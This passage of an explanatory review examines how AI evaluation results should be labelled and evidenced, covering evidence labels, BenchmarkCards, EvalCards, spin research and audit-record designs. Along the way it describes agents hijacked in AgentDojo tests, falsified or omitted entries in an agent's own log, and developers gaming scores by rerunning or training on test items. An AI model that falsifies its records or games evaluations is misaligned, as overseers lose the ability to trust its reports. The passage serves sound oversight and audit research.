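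| MEASURED | A test measured a property of the software directly, possibly in simulation | 51 | The API replied to all 400 requests |
| MEASURED SYNTH. | The measurement depends on artificial cases | 5 | The detector flagged 2.0% of replies to requests that the tester wrote |
| STRUCTURAL | Someone inspected the code or design instead of testing it in live use | 22 | The app's code sends every reply through a filter |
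| PARTIAL PROXY | The test measured a lesser stand-in for the target | 1 | The API result stands in for the app |
| OUT OF SCOPE | The necessary evidence or equipment is missing | 3 | Assistant A protects private data |
| ERRATUM | A test contradicted a published number | 1 | The tile's 96.5% is the share of harmless replies |

PARTIAL PROXY keeps readers from mistaking a substitute test for the real one, which is especially easy to do when the result looks good. Spivey and Huang set one target that checks inside protected hardware should finish within 150 milliseconds. They had no such hardware, so they timed the checks in ordinary software, where they took 0.0968 milliseconds. Without the label, the system would appear to have beaten its target by a factor of about 1,500.

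The word MEASURED is less helpful, because many readers will take it to mean "measured in real use". Spivey and Huang also apply it to simulations, and only the first of their four testing stages ran a language model. They explain this clearly in the paper, but people who saw only the label on a slide would miss the explanation.

In the register, 95 of the 96 claims that Spivey and Huang could test met their criteria, and all 148 automated checks passed. A check passes when the verification software does what it should, which can include correctly identifying a false claim, so the 148 passes don't show that all 99 claims are true.

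The false claim concerns a setting meant to keep a measure of numerical instability below 10,000. When this measure is high, small errors in the input can cause large errors in the result. The earlier paper gave the setting as about 0.066, which works when three of the four inputs stay fixed at 3, 4 and 5. Over the full range of all four inputs, however, the measure reaches about 479,000, and keeping it below 10,000 requires a setting of about 0.326. The claim was a small case of scope creep because it extended a result from one line of cases to the whole range. The check for this claim passes because it reproduces the error and confirms that the register marks the claim as an ERRATUM.

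A check can also pass by confirming that a claim is OUT OF SCOPE, such as the claim that the protected hardware can prove its identity within 2.5 seconds of starting. So although every check passed, only 95 of the register's 99 claims (96%) are supported. Spivey and Huang also wrote the criteria, so the 95 are only as convincing as those criteria.

### Labels for how well a claim stands

In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) audit records from Praxa, an AI agent system, and provide six statuses for claims about it: VERIFIED, SUPPORTED, PRELIMINARY, HYPOTHESIS, NOT ESTABLISHED and REJECTED. These statuses grade how well the evidence supports a claim, whereas Spivey and Huang's labels mostly identify the kind of evidence behind it.

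Claims based on the same result can have different statuses. Praxa's developers compared two ways of condensing a long conversation to reduce the text the model has to read. With the model provider's built-in method, the follow-up request used 600 input tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10,695, a saving of 94.39%. But the request that triggered the condensing saved nothing, and the saving across both requests was 46.54%. Creadore and Woakz verified both calculations but didn't repeat the experiment. They classify a saving in total cost as NOT ESTABLISHED because the comparison used only one conversation and the billing records were incomplete.

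NOT ESTABLISHED means that the audit lacks the evidence to support a claim. Dashboards need to distinguish it from REJECTED, which means that the claim is false. "Assistant A refuses harmful requests in Hindi" is NOT ESTABLISHED because nobody has tested it. "The detector flags 2% on every host" is REJECTED because it flagged 6.5% on Host C. An explanation for the difference, such as a missing filter, is a HYPOTHESIS.

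The audit also shows why a label has to define what the number counts. One Praxa report listed zero failures at its release gate, although 27 of 139 test cases had failed. The developers had exempted known gaps from the gate, so the release passed with a count that left out those 27 failures.

In another case, Praxa's database had a column for how long each tool call took. The 99th percentile was almost 25 days, because the column included the time abandoned calls had sat in the database. For completed calls timed by the server, it was about 38 seconds. Creadore and Woakz propose recording the start event, the end event and the source of each measurement, but they haven't tested whether this prevents mistakes.

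Creadore gives a Praxa email address, so the people behind both vocabularies had a stake in the work they were labelling. The labels make their judgements easier to check, but the judgements still aren't independent.

### Tiers, ceilings and expiry dates

Gilda and Gilda, who object to averaging benchmark scores when one quality depends on another, also want every score labelled with a tier for the strength of its evidence, a scope declaration and an expiry date. Each tier sets a ceiling on how much trust the evidence can justify, however large the sample is.

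| Tier | Kind of evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | A language model as judge, or labels from crowd workers | 0.70 |
| F1 | A structured rubric or an automatic metric | 0.85 |
| F2 | A controlled human evaluation, or an A/B test that compares two versions | 0.95 |
| F3 | A mathematical proof or a formally proved property | 1.00 |

Gilda and Gilda write that the ceilings "are not arbitrary", but the numbers don't follow from the findings they cite. For the 0.70 ceiling, they cite a result that models' self-assessments are only 25% to 39% faithful. That research examined whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, not how accurately it grades another model's work. Even if the figures applied to grading, they wouldn't justify a ceiling of 0.70. The other finding they cite for this tier is that judge models favour polished answers over correct ones. This is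 a good reason to distrust judge models, but it doesn't show how much to distrust them.

The evidence for the 0.95 arguably points to a lower number. Gilda and Gilda cite research on repeated human evaluations of generated text, and report that most failed to reproduce the original result. System rankings from the original and repeated studies often correlated below 0.8. A correlation can't be converted directly into a ceiling on trust, but it is hard to see how correlations this low support 0.95. They cite no finding for the 0.85. A proof does deserve full trust as a proof, though people can still misapply the property it establishes.

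Using the ceilings also mixes up how well a model performed with how far to trust the measurement. Gilda and Gilda compare them directly with benchmark scores, noting that a 0.97 on one set of science questions exceeds the F1 ceiling. If Assistant A's detector is a language model, a ceiling of 0.70 would turn the 98.0% of replies it left unflagged into 70%. A reader would conclude that up to 30% of the replies were harmful, which the test gives no reason to believe. The tester has also checked this detector against human labels, which is much better evidence about its reliability than a general ceiling for all model judges. The tiers may be useful as a rough ranking when nobody has done such a check. Elsewhere in the paper, Gilda and Gilda more fairly describe them as defaults that the research community still has to calibrate.

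The scope declaration covers the task, language, range of model sizes and date, and is easy to accept. Gilda and Gilda also suggest that evidence from a somewhat different setting should count for less, but they give no formula. Until someone has tested Assistant A in both English and Hindi, any weight given to its English result as evidence about Hindi would be a guess.

The expiry dates depend on the tier. A crowd worker's label might be valid for weeks, a controlled human study for months and a proof indefinitely. After that, the evidence's reliability falls to a minimum meaning "uncertain, not disproved". Treating old evidence as uncertain is sensible, but its tier is a poor guide to when it goes out of date. If Assistant A's developer replaces the model tomorrow, a careful human study of today's version will be out of date just as quickly as a machine-graded one. The expiry date should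 instead depend on how often the system changes and how soon the test items are likely to leak. Gilda and Gilda cite an estimate of six to twelve months for leaks from fixed public test sets, and leave testing their own expiry dates to future work.

They also anticipate two practical objections: the tiers could become bureaucratic, and they could discourage new methods that don't fit any tier. They reply that the tiers are adjustable defaults. But a regulator or customer could still turn a default into a fixed rule, and a developer might then choose the method with the highest ceiling instead of the one that best answers the question.

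The other objection is that teams could rerun a test just to get a new date. Gilda and Gilda reply that rerunning a weak test extends only weak evidence. That doesn't solve the problem for Assistant A, because the developer could train the model on the 400 requests, run them again and publish a better score with a recent date, within the same tier. A label can show this by giving the age of the items as well as the date of the run. It would be better still to retest on a new draw from the pool.

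The format of the label will also change. Gilda and Gilda revised the output format of their testing software 13 times in five weeks, usually because an analysis needed information they hadn't been recording. Each label should therefore include its format version, so that readers can tell a field the tester left blank from one that didn't exist yet.

### BenchmarkCards and EvalCards

Longer documents can hold what doesn't fit in a label. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose BenchmarkCards, which list what a benchmark assumes about how people will use a model. The benchmark's designers answer the card's questions once, and anyone considering a particular use then fills in another column, headed "Holds at deployment?".

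Their example is a medical benchmark whose questions were written by physicians. Each question contained all the necessary information in one message, and the model's answer counted as the final decision. These assumptions all fail at least partly for a chatbot that patients will use at home, because patients write their own questions, leave out information, exchange several messages and decide for themselves what to do.

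Raman and colleagues use data from a randomised trial to estimate how much this matters. The models identified the medical condition in 95% of cases on the benchmark. Accuracy fell to 83% with single messages written by patients, and to 64% with conversations of several messages. When people used the models and gave the final answer themselves, 34% of their answers were correct.

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of this drop to *task assumptions*, which testers can check by comparing conversations, and the other 30 to *outcome assumptions*, which concern what people do with the answers. A better benchmark can't settle the outcome assumptions, because someone has to observe the people. The split is approximate, and each assumption's share depends on the order in which the researchers relax them. The researchers also filled in this card after the trial, so it doesn't show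 that a card would have led anyone to expect so large a gap.

Assistant A's test relies on both kinds of assumption. The first is that people who want harmful help ask for it in a single English message, which the tester could check against real conversations. The second is that a flagged reply is one that helps someone cause harm, which the tester could check only with evidence of what people do with the replies.

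EvalCards describe a model instead of a benchmark. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues designed them in *EvalCards* (2025) after reviewing 68 papers on problems in evaluation reporting. An EvalCard lists the model's input and output types, the languages tested, the score on each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, the safety results and any outside risk assessments. The Evaluation Cards that Reuel and colleagues used to audit published records are a separate project.

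| | BenchmarkCard | EvalCard | Scope label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One benchmark | One model | One score |
| Who fills it in | The benchmark's designers, then each prospective user | The model's developer | Whoever publishes the score |
| Example | The 400-request test assumes single English messages | Assistant A's scores on all its safety tests | 8 of 400 flagged through the developer's API on March 3 |
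| What a reader still lacks | Any model's result | The uncertainty and the grader's error rate | Results from other tests |

Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models, using the public information they could find. They found no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemini Flash 2.0, and no outside risk assessment for any of the three. The third model, OLMo 2, had one safety score, an average over six datasets. Qwen's release announcement mentioned 119 languages in training, but the benchmarks covered only 63. A customer who saw "119 languages" could easily assume the developer had tested all of them.

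The cards also show how a label can itself introduce errors. Each benchmark score goes either in a "zero-shot" column, for prompts without worked examples, or in one for "alternative prompting". When the researchers couldn't find out which method a developer had used, they put the score in the second column. They explain this in the text, but someone who saw only the card would think the developer had used a special prompt. The entry "N.A" can mean either that the developer didn't run the test or that it didn't publish the result. A scope label should use different words for "not tested", "not disclosed" and "unknown".

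### Whether readers heed labels

Labels are useful only if they change what readers believe. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that EvalCards do this, and they call for studies of whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. The best experiments so far come from medicine, where researchers have studied "spin", or wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Even there the evidence is thin, as only two of the 35 reports covered in the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017) examined how spin affects readers' interpretation.

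In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues showed 300 clinicians the abstracts of cancer trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant. Half read an original abstract with spin, and half read a version the researchers had rewritten without it. Those who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also considered the trial less rigorous but were more interested in reading the full article. Evidently, readers can notice that a study is weak and still be influenced by its exaggerated conclusion.

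The effect was larger among the general public. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues recruited 900 people from an online community for patients and caregivers. Each person read one news story, with or without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

| Research behind the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
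|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These are large differences, but they don't show what a caveat achieves on its own, because the researchers removed the spin by changing headlines, deleting exaggerated language and adding cautions in the same stories. The trials are therefore good evidence for replacing the green tile with an accurate one, but much weaker evidence for keeping it and adding a label.

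Readers also remained optimistic after the rewriting. The standard caution for animal and laboratory studies stated that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage win approval for patients. Readers of the rewritten stories about these studies still gave an average rating of 5.8. They were rating benefit, not approval, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a rating above the midpoint is hard to reconcile with such poor odds.

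Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, come closer to isolating the effect of a caveat. They gave people the same news stories with and without one. Readers judged the researchers to be more cautious when there was a caveat, and found the stories just as interesting and understandable. In a mock newsroom, caveats had no effect on which press releases journalism students considered worth publishing. But "How confident do you think the researchers are?" doesn't measure whether readers believe the result, so a reader could notice the caution and still accept the broad claim.

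Bott and colleagues point out that caveats usually come at the end of a story, when readers have already drawn their conclusions, and that people often hold on to a first impression after a correction. In some studies, people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire, and later that the closet was empty. Many still mention the cylinders when asked about the cause. A footnote under "Safety 96.5%" might fail in the same way. It is probably safer to state the limit in the claim itself, as the rewritten tile does with "flagged" and the names of the hosts.

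A label also has to stay with the score when someone repeats it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this with 312 press releases from nine press offices. For a random selection, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. The press offices rejected 45 of the 111 suggestions. Such statements appeared in 15% of the news from the selected press releases and 10% of the news from the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was weak because many press releases in both groups didn't contain what the researchers intended.

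Adams and colleagues also grouped the press releases by what they actually contained. When a press release included such a caveat, only 20% of the resulting news did too, compared with none when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, but the explanation is fairly obvious, since journalists can't copy a caveat that isn't there. When the press release's headline and main claims matched the strength of the evidence, 60% of news headlines did as well, compared with 32% otherwise. This is another reason to put the limits in the claim itself.

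Careful wording may not reduce the attention developers get. In the randomised comparison, 53% of press releases in the groups assigned a causality statement received news coverage, compared with 56% of the rest, so there was no clear penalty. An earlier observational study, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), found that 63% of press releases with a caveat about cause and effect received coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. These results may not extend to social media, where people tend to share posts less often when the posts express more uncertainty.

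All of these results concern medical and science stories, and labels may work differently beside AI scores. A patient reading about a new drug has little to compare it with, whereas a company choosing a model may have several labelled scores side by side and a technical team to interpret them, which could make labels more effective. But people spend less time reading a number in a coloured tile than a news story, and they may never look at the text beside it. None of the experiments measured which product people chose.

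A trial with Assistant A could test this directly. Researchers could randomly show people one of four versions: the green tile or the rewritten tile, each with or without the full label. Participants would then choose a host and say whether the score applies to requests in Hindi. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the wording, which Boutron and colleagues' trials couldn't do. If half of the people who saw the green tile alone wrongly said yes, about 170 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%.

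## Evidence requirements: what must be recorded before a claim is made

An *evidence requirement* is a rule about what a tester must record before anyone makes a given claim. It determines what may go on the scope label's line for the supported claim. The team sets the rule before seeing the score, because afterwards it already knows which conclusion it would like to draw, which could sway the decision.

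### When a record settles a claim

A record settles a claim only if no two possible situations would leave the same record while the claim is true in one and false in the other. Three papers apply versions of this test. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) applies it to decisions, *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) to experiments with AI agents, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) to companies' statements about their agents.

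In symbols, let *s* be a possible situation, *E*(*s*) the record it would leave, and *C*(*s*) whether the claim is true in it. The record settles the claim if, for every pair of possible situations,

*E*(*s*₁) = *E*(*s*₂) implies *C*(*s*₁) = *C*(*s*₂).

Equivalently, there is some rule φ that gives the right answer from the record alone, so that *C* = φ ∘ *E*.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that an assistant's flag rate is under 3% in its app. For simplicity, suppose also that only four assistants are possible and that their flag rates are exact, with no sampling error.

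| | Flag rate, API | Flag rate, app | "Under 3% in the app" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | True |
| Assistant 2 | 2.0% | 6.5% | False |
| Assistant 3 | 10% | 10% | False |
| Assistant 4 | 10% | 12% | False |

If the API rate is 10%, the developer has Assistant 3 or Assistant 4. The claim is false for both, so the API result is enough to reject it, even though it doesn't reveal the app's exact rate. If the API rate is 2.0%, the developer has Assistant 1 or Assistant 2. The claim is true for one and false for the other, so the API result can't show whether it is true. Measuring the app shows whether the claim is true for all four assistants.

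No calculation on the API results can fill this gap. Any statistic *T* is computed from the results *E* by some formula *h*, so *T* = *h*(*E*). Assistants 1 and 2 have the same *E*, so they must have the same *T*, whether *T* is an average, a confidence interval or a safety grade. Mansouri and Arai prove the general version. If some rule ψ gave the right answer from *T*, then ψ ∘ *h* would give the right answer from *E*, but no rule can do that.

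The answer also depends on which situations count as possible. If the list also included an Assistant 5, with a rate of 10% through the API but 1% in the app, where a filter blocks most harmful replies, an API rate of 10% would no longer settle the claim. This is realistic, because in Anthropic's own tests Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses less often in the app than through the API. Leaving such a case off the list can make weak evidence look conclusive, so readers need to see the list.

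The same recorded outcomes can be enough to support one claim but not a closely related one. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) scored the same outcomes in five ways, using results from AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Claude 3.5 had the lowest attack-success rate under all five methods. Gemini 2.0 had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini under the published method (20.8% versus 27.2%), but a higher one under a method that accounts for whether the agent did its ordinary task (32.0% versus 19.7%). Qin and Tong regard that method as disputed. If readers accept it as reasonable, the outcomes show that Claude 3.5 came first but not which model came second.

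### When the claim leads to a decision

Mansouri and Arai ask whether the evidence determines the right action. They group cases with identical evidence and call a group mixed if the right action differs between its members. Assistants 1 and 2 form a mixed group for a developer who will release an app only if its flag rate is under 3%.

This was tried on Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds for which the right answers were already known. The evidence was a compound's results on seven of the tests, and the decision depended on another test, SR-p53. One policy always chose the most common answer in a compound's group. A more cautious policy decided at once only if at least 50 earlier compounds had the same seven results and all of them agreed on SR-p53. It sent every other compound for the SR-p53 test.

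In JARVIS, a collection of materials data and models, the evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the decision depended on the material's band gap, which affects how well it conducts electricity. The cautious policy again decided only when all comparable earlier cases agreed.

| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| False decisions from benchmark evidence alone | 1.19% | 20.3% |
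| False decisions under the cautious policy | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cases the cautious policy decided at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Cases it sent for measurement | 99.34% | 97.54% |

The cautious policy made few mistakes because it looked up the answer in nearly every case. Testing every Tox21 compound would have removed the remaining errors with less than 1% more tests. Those errors all came from the compounds that the policy decided immediately. Dividing the averages suggests that it got about 4% of these wrong, compared with 1.19% for the policy that decided everything. Fifty matching results only rule out a disagreement rate above 5.8% at 95% confidence.

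The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the benchmark results settled very few decisions than that the policy can identify the safe ones. The cautious policy's extra measurements are worthwhile only if each costs less than 1.18% of what a false decision costs for Tox21, or less than 20.7% for JARVIS.

Recording more information can settle more cases, even without measuring the answer itself. A classifier that used only the seven Tox21 tests decided 1.55% of compounds. When Mansouri and Arai added descriptions of each compound's chemical structure, it decided 92.0%, with false decisions at 0.95%. For Assistants 1 and 2, a record of the app's prompt and filters might also settle more cases, if the developer had evidence of how those settings affect the flag rate.

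### Whether the record includes every run

A record can be detailed enough to settle a claim and still leave out inconvenient runs. Zhu and Chang therefore distinguish *sufficiency* from *coverage*. Evidence is sufficient if someone could recalculate the claim from what the team kept. Coverage is whether that evidence includes every run the team committed to.

Suppose Assistant A's tester sent the 400 requests three times and published only the run with the fewest flags. If the file contained every response and setting, anyone could recount the 8 flags. But that count would be poor evidence of how Assistant A usually responds, and readers couldn't tell from the file that there were two other runs.

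ClaimReceipt is a set of rules and software that addresses both problems. The team signs a list of planned runs before starting any of them, and each run must produce a signed receipt. The software compares the receipts with the list, recalculates the claims and gives one of three verdicts. *Pass* means the evidence meets the claim's requirements. *Invalid* means the evidence shows a known violation, such as a comparison in which the two groups had different rules. *Inconclusive* means evidence is missing or too imprecise.

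Zhu and Chang tested this on simulated hotel bookings between AI buyers and sellers, using 30 runs they had committed to in advance. Coverage passed when all 30 receipts were present. When they withheld one receipt, the coverage verdict became Inconclusive, even though the other 29 were valid. When they withheld the buyers' private data instead, coverage still passed, but every economic claim became Inconclusive.

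They also worked out how many of 12 claims each kind of record could settle.

| Record | Claims settled |
|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0 of 12 |
| Transcripts and scores | 0 of 12 |
| An ordinary signed log | 0 of 12 |
| Full record of a single transaction, including private data | 6 of 12 |
| Full ClaimReceipt record | 12 of 12 |

Transcripts are not enough to support the claims, which depend on things nobody mentions in the conversation. A buyer's gain is the value they place on the room, minus the price and the value of their best alternative. Two buyers could have identical conversations and pay the same price while one gains far more than the other.

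The 12 out of 12 result isn't surprising, because Zhu and Chang designed the record around those 12 claims. The zeros also depend on which claims they chose. A transcript would show whether the seller offered breakfast, for example, but that isn't one of the 12.

The software also reproduced all five verdicts from a manual audit of 1,392 older records. The same two researchers had done that audit, so the agreement shows only that the software follows their rules, which could still be wrong. They tested it in only one simulated market, and one operator held all the signing keys. The system can't detect runs outside the committed list, so a team could experiment privately until it found a favourable setup, then sign a list and start the official runs.

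Outsiders may also struggle to apply the rules. Zhu and Chang gave a language model the specification and 11 faults to judge. It ran out of space before answering in the planned format. In a later run that departed from the plan, it gave 10 usable answers, and 3 of the 11 cases matched the software's verdicts. Zhu and Chang concluded that the specification wasn't yet clear enough, mainly because it didn't state whether each fault happened before or after the team committed its evidence. Because they tested only one reader, they can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the specification and how much from the model misreading it.

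### Who writes the record

Zhao considers a company that claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. If the agent writes the only log, it could leave out an unapproved email, and an auditor couldn't tell from the log. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they protect only the entries that the agent wrote. In an experiment Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's own software kept. A check for tampering found none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

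Contradicting the company's claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One email without an approval is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no email is missing from the record, such as the log of a mail server that every message must pass through. If neither kind of evidence is available, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. The company example is invented, and nobody has tested how well auditors would apply the method. A buyer can already ask a vendor which records the agent doesn't write.

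### Minimum evidence for six kinds of claim

The table applies these ideas to Assistant A. Each row gives the minimum evidence that could support the claim, provided the result is favourable.

| Kind of claim | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| These items | "The detector flagged 8 of these 400 responses" | The requests, responses and labels, with the exact system configuration and the date |
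| Similar items | "About 2% of similar requests draw flags" | All of the above, the method of drawing the requests from a larger pool, and an interval that allows for that choice |
| Another host | "The flag rate is also about 2% on Host B" | A run of the same requests on Host B, and a check of the detector on Host B's responses |
| Real use | "Few people get harmful help from the app" | A sample of real conversations, or a test that the tester has compared with them, and human labels for a sample of the replies |
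| Absence of a behaviour | "Assistant A leaks private data in under 1% of attempts" | Prompts that try to cause leaks, a detector with a known sensitivity, and enough attempts to establish the limit |
| Cause | "The new filter lowered the flag rate" | Runs with and without the filter and no other differences, repeated often enough to separate the change from ordinary variation |

A claim about any of these also needs a list of the planned runs if the tester could have chosen which ones to publish. When a claim combines several rows, the pieces of evidence must be linked, and Reynolds's five fields are for linking them.

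The row on absence mentions a limit because no finite test can show that a behaviour never happens. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that even showing that a failure is very rare takes a very large number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many. Kaur works at APIsec, a security company. Suppose the question is whether a model's harm rate is *p* or half of *p*, and a test of *n* independent prompts finds no harm. The result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of

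[(1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*)]ⁿ.

A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts if *p* is 1%, about 46,000 if *p* is one in 10,000, and about 4.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Existing benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Testers therefore also need to know how often the attacks work on safe models, which a published attack-success rate doesn't show.

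*When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) gives an example for claims about cause. Zhu and Chang tested whether two marketplace rules increased the total gain to buyers and sellers in simulated hotel bookings. They later noticed that sellers under the rules offered a basic room with optional extras, while the other sellers offered one package that the buyer had to accept or refuse whole. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of the rules with the effect of more flexible offers. The table shows the results when both groups used the same format.

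| Size of the AI model (parameters) | Original effect | Effect with the same format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

The original scores were real, but either the rules or the format could have produced them. The corrected scores don't settle the question either, because Zhu and Chang ran each buyer only once under each condition. They then ran the four buyers with the largest gains from the 14-billion-parameter model three more times, and the average gain fell from 229 to 37.6 (95% interval −34.2 to 109.3). Some fall was likely, since they had picked the most extreme results. They conclude that they don't know whether the rules work.

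### Checking a claim before it reaches the page

A table of requirements helps only if someone consults it before publishing. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that makes this check for research papers written with AI assistance. Each claim must have a record that links the research question, the evidence required for that kind of claim, the files that contain the evidence, a decision on whether they meet the requirement, and the scope that the paper may give the claim. If a link is missing or doesn't match, the system downgrades or blocks the claim.

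The evidence required depends on the kind of claim. A specification is enough to support "the system records a fingerprint of each file", which describes the design. The claim that these fingerprints make research more reproducible would need a controlled experiment. People write the requirements, and software checks whether the files satisfy them.

A blocked claim stays in the register with the reason it was blocked. For Assistant A, the entry "safe in the app" would carry the note "no test of the app". The team can then see which test to run next, and a failed result is less likely to disappear. Xia and Wang followed their own rule. Until they had run an experiment, they blocked the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims.

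That experiment used 16 research tasks, each run three times. The share of unsupported claims was about 4.9% with ResearchLoop and 13.3% with an ordinary prompt, a difference of 8.43 percentage points. A comparison by task gave a p-value of 0.081, so the evidence is suggestive at best. An earlier experiment with 225 runs found that the evidence check had no effect.

The measure was also generous to ResearchLoop. The audit counted a claim as supported if it referred to an existing file, table or calculation, so a model could score well by citing something irrelevant. The system's own checks have the same weakness, since many only confirm that a file exists. An audit report could be in the right folder and conclude that the claim is false, so someone still has to read the evidence. Xia and Wang acknowledge that a traceable claim can still be weak, and that checks like these can turn into paperwork.

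### Publishing the result for each item

In their census, Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct past claims for 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create, and succeeded for only 14. For 103 of the other 110, they classified the first obstacle in a single review. In 47 cases, nothing tied the available evidence to the claim. Another 35 lacked the results needed for a comparison, and 9 lacked the judge's decisions.

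The census covers one version of one collection, so 110 out of 124 isn't an estimate for the whole field. The count also doesn't show that the claims were false. The code for running the tests was often available, but rerunning them produces new evidence and can't show what an old claim was based on.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. For the sufficiency test, item-level data keeps distinctions that an average removes. For Assistant A, a list of the labels for each request would show whether the same 8 requests were flagged before and after the developer rewrote the system prompt.

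The paper gives an example from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests. One task states facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 questions by which models got them right, the groups matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. This pattern, which an average score would not show, suggests that the scores partly reflect which animals a model tends to name, and not only its ability to reason.

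Item records can also expose faulty questions. On some items in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models that did well on the rest of the test did no better than weaker models, or did worse. Such items may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Experts had reviewed the questions before publication, but item records are a useful second check.

Publishing on this scale is feasible. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format and a repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with item records where contributors supply them. The repository keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, the model LLaMA 65B has reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because the testing software differed.

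One objection to publishing test items is that developers could train on them. According to the paper, evaluators can keep some items private, limit access to verified researchers or delay publication, and open lists help developers remove test items from their training data. Open lists help only if developers want to remove the items, so delay and restricted access are better protection. Another objection is the extra work. The responses already exist after a test, but someone has to convert and check the files, and a shared archive needs long-term funding.

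Publishing a safety test's harmful requests and successful answers could help people cause harm. Assistant A's tester could instead publish an identifier, a category and a label for each request, and let approved auditors read the text. The public could then see whether flags moved between requests, though only the auditors could check the labels.

Item records can't replace a missing test. If Assistants 1 and 2 give identical responses through the API, publishing every response won't show which assistant has a 6.5% flag rate in its app.

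### Whether the standard is too strict

Applied literally, the sufficiency test would exclude nearly every useful claim. A sample of 400 requests can't rule out a different result on the rest of the pool, and nobody can test an app on conversations that haven't happened yet. People still have to choose products and approve releases despite these limits.

One answer is to claim that something is probable and require evidence for the probability. Suppose the flag rate in Assistant A's pool is either 2% or 4%. A result of 8 flags in 400 is nearly 13 times as likely at 2% as at 4%. This strongly supports the lower rate but doesn't settle the question.

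In the same calculation, Assistants 1 and 2 have the same API rate, so any API result is equally likely from either and can't help tell them apart. Kaur makes the general point that rescoring and averaging can't add evidence the test didn't collect. The claim about the app therefore needs other evidence. If the developer had 100 comparable assistants with API rates of about 2%, and 90 had app rates under 3%, it could reasonably claim that the new app's rate is probably under 3%. The record would then have to include those 100 assistants and explain how the developer chose them.

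The developer can also rule out situations on the list by stating an assumption as part of the claim. For example, assuming that the app's flag rate is the same as the API's rules out Assistant 2, so a 2.0% API result is enough to establish the claim. The developer should write "if the app behaves like the API, its flag rate is under 3%", so that a reader who doubts the condition knows what to check.

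Some assumptions are much harder to check than others. Raman and colleagues separate assumptions about conversations from assumptions about what people do with the answers. They describe a study of health workers who decided which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred notes written with a language model's help, but the model didn't improve their choice of patients to test. Someone had to observe the decisions to find this out, so better conversation data wouldn't have been enough. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a benchmark and then testing the assumptions in stages, with behavioural studies or trials for those that depend on people. A developer who can't afford such a study can still publish the benchmark result and state the untested assumption alongside it.

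Finally, a record may justify a decision without settling the claim behind it. Mansouri and Arai give a version of their test that tolerates small losses. For each action *a*, find the largest extra loss it could cause compared with the best action, across all the situations *s* that fit the evidence:

max over *s* of [*L*(*a*, *s*) − min over *a*′ of *L*(*a*′, *s*)].

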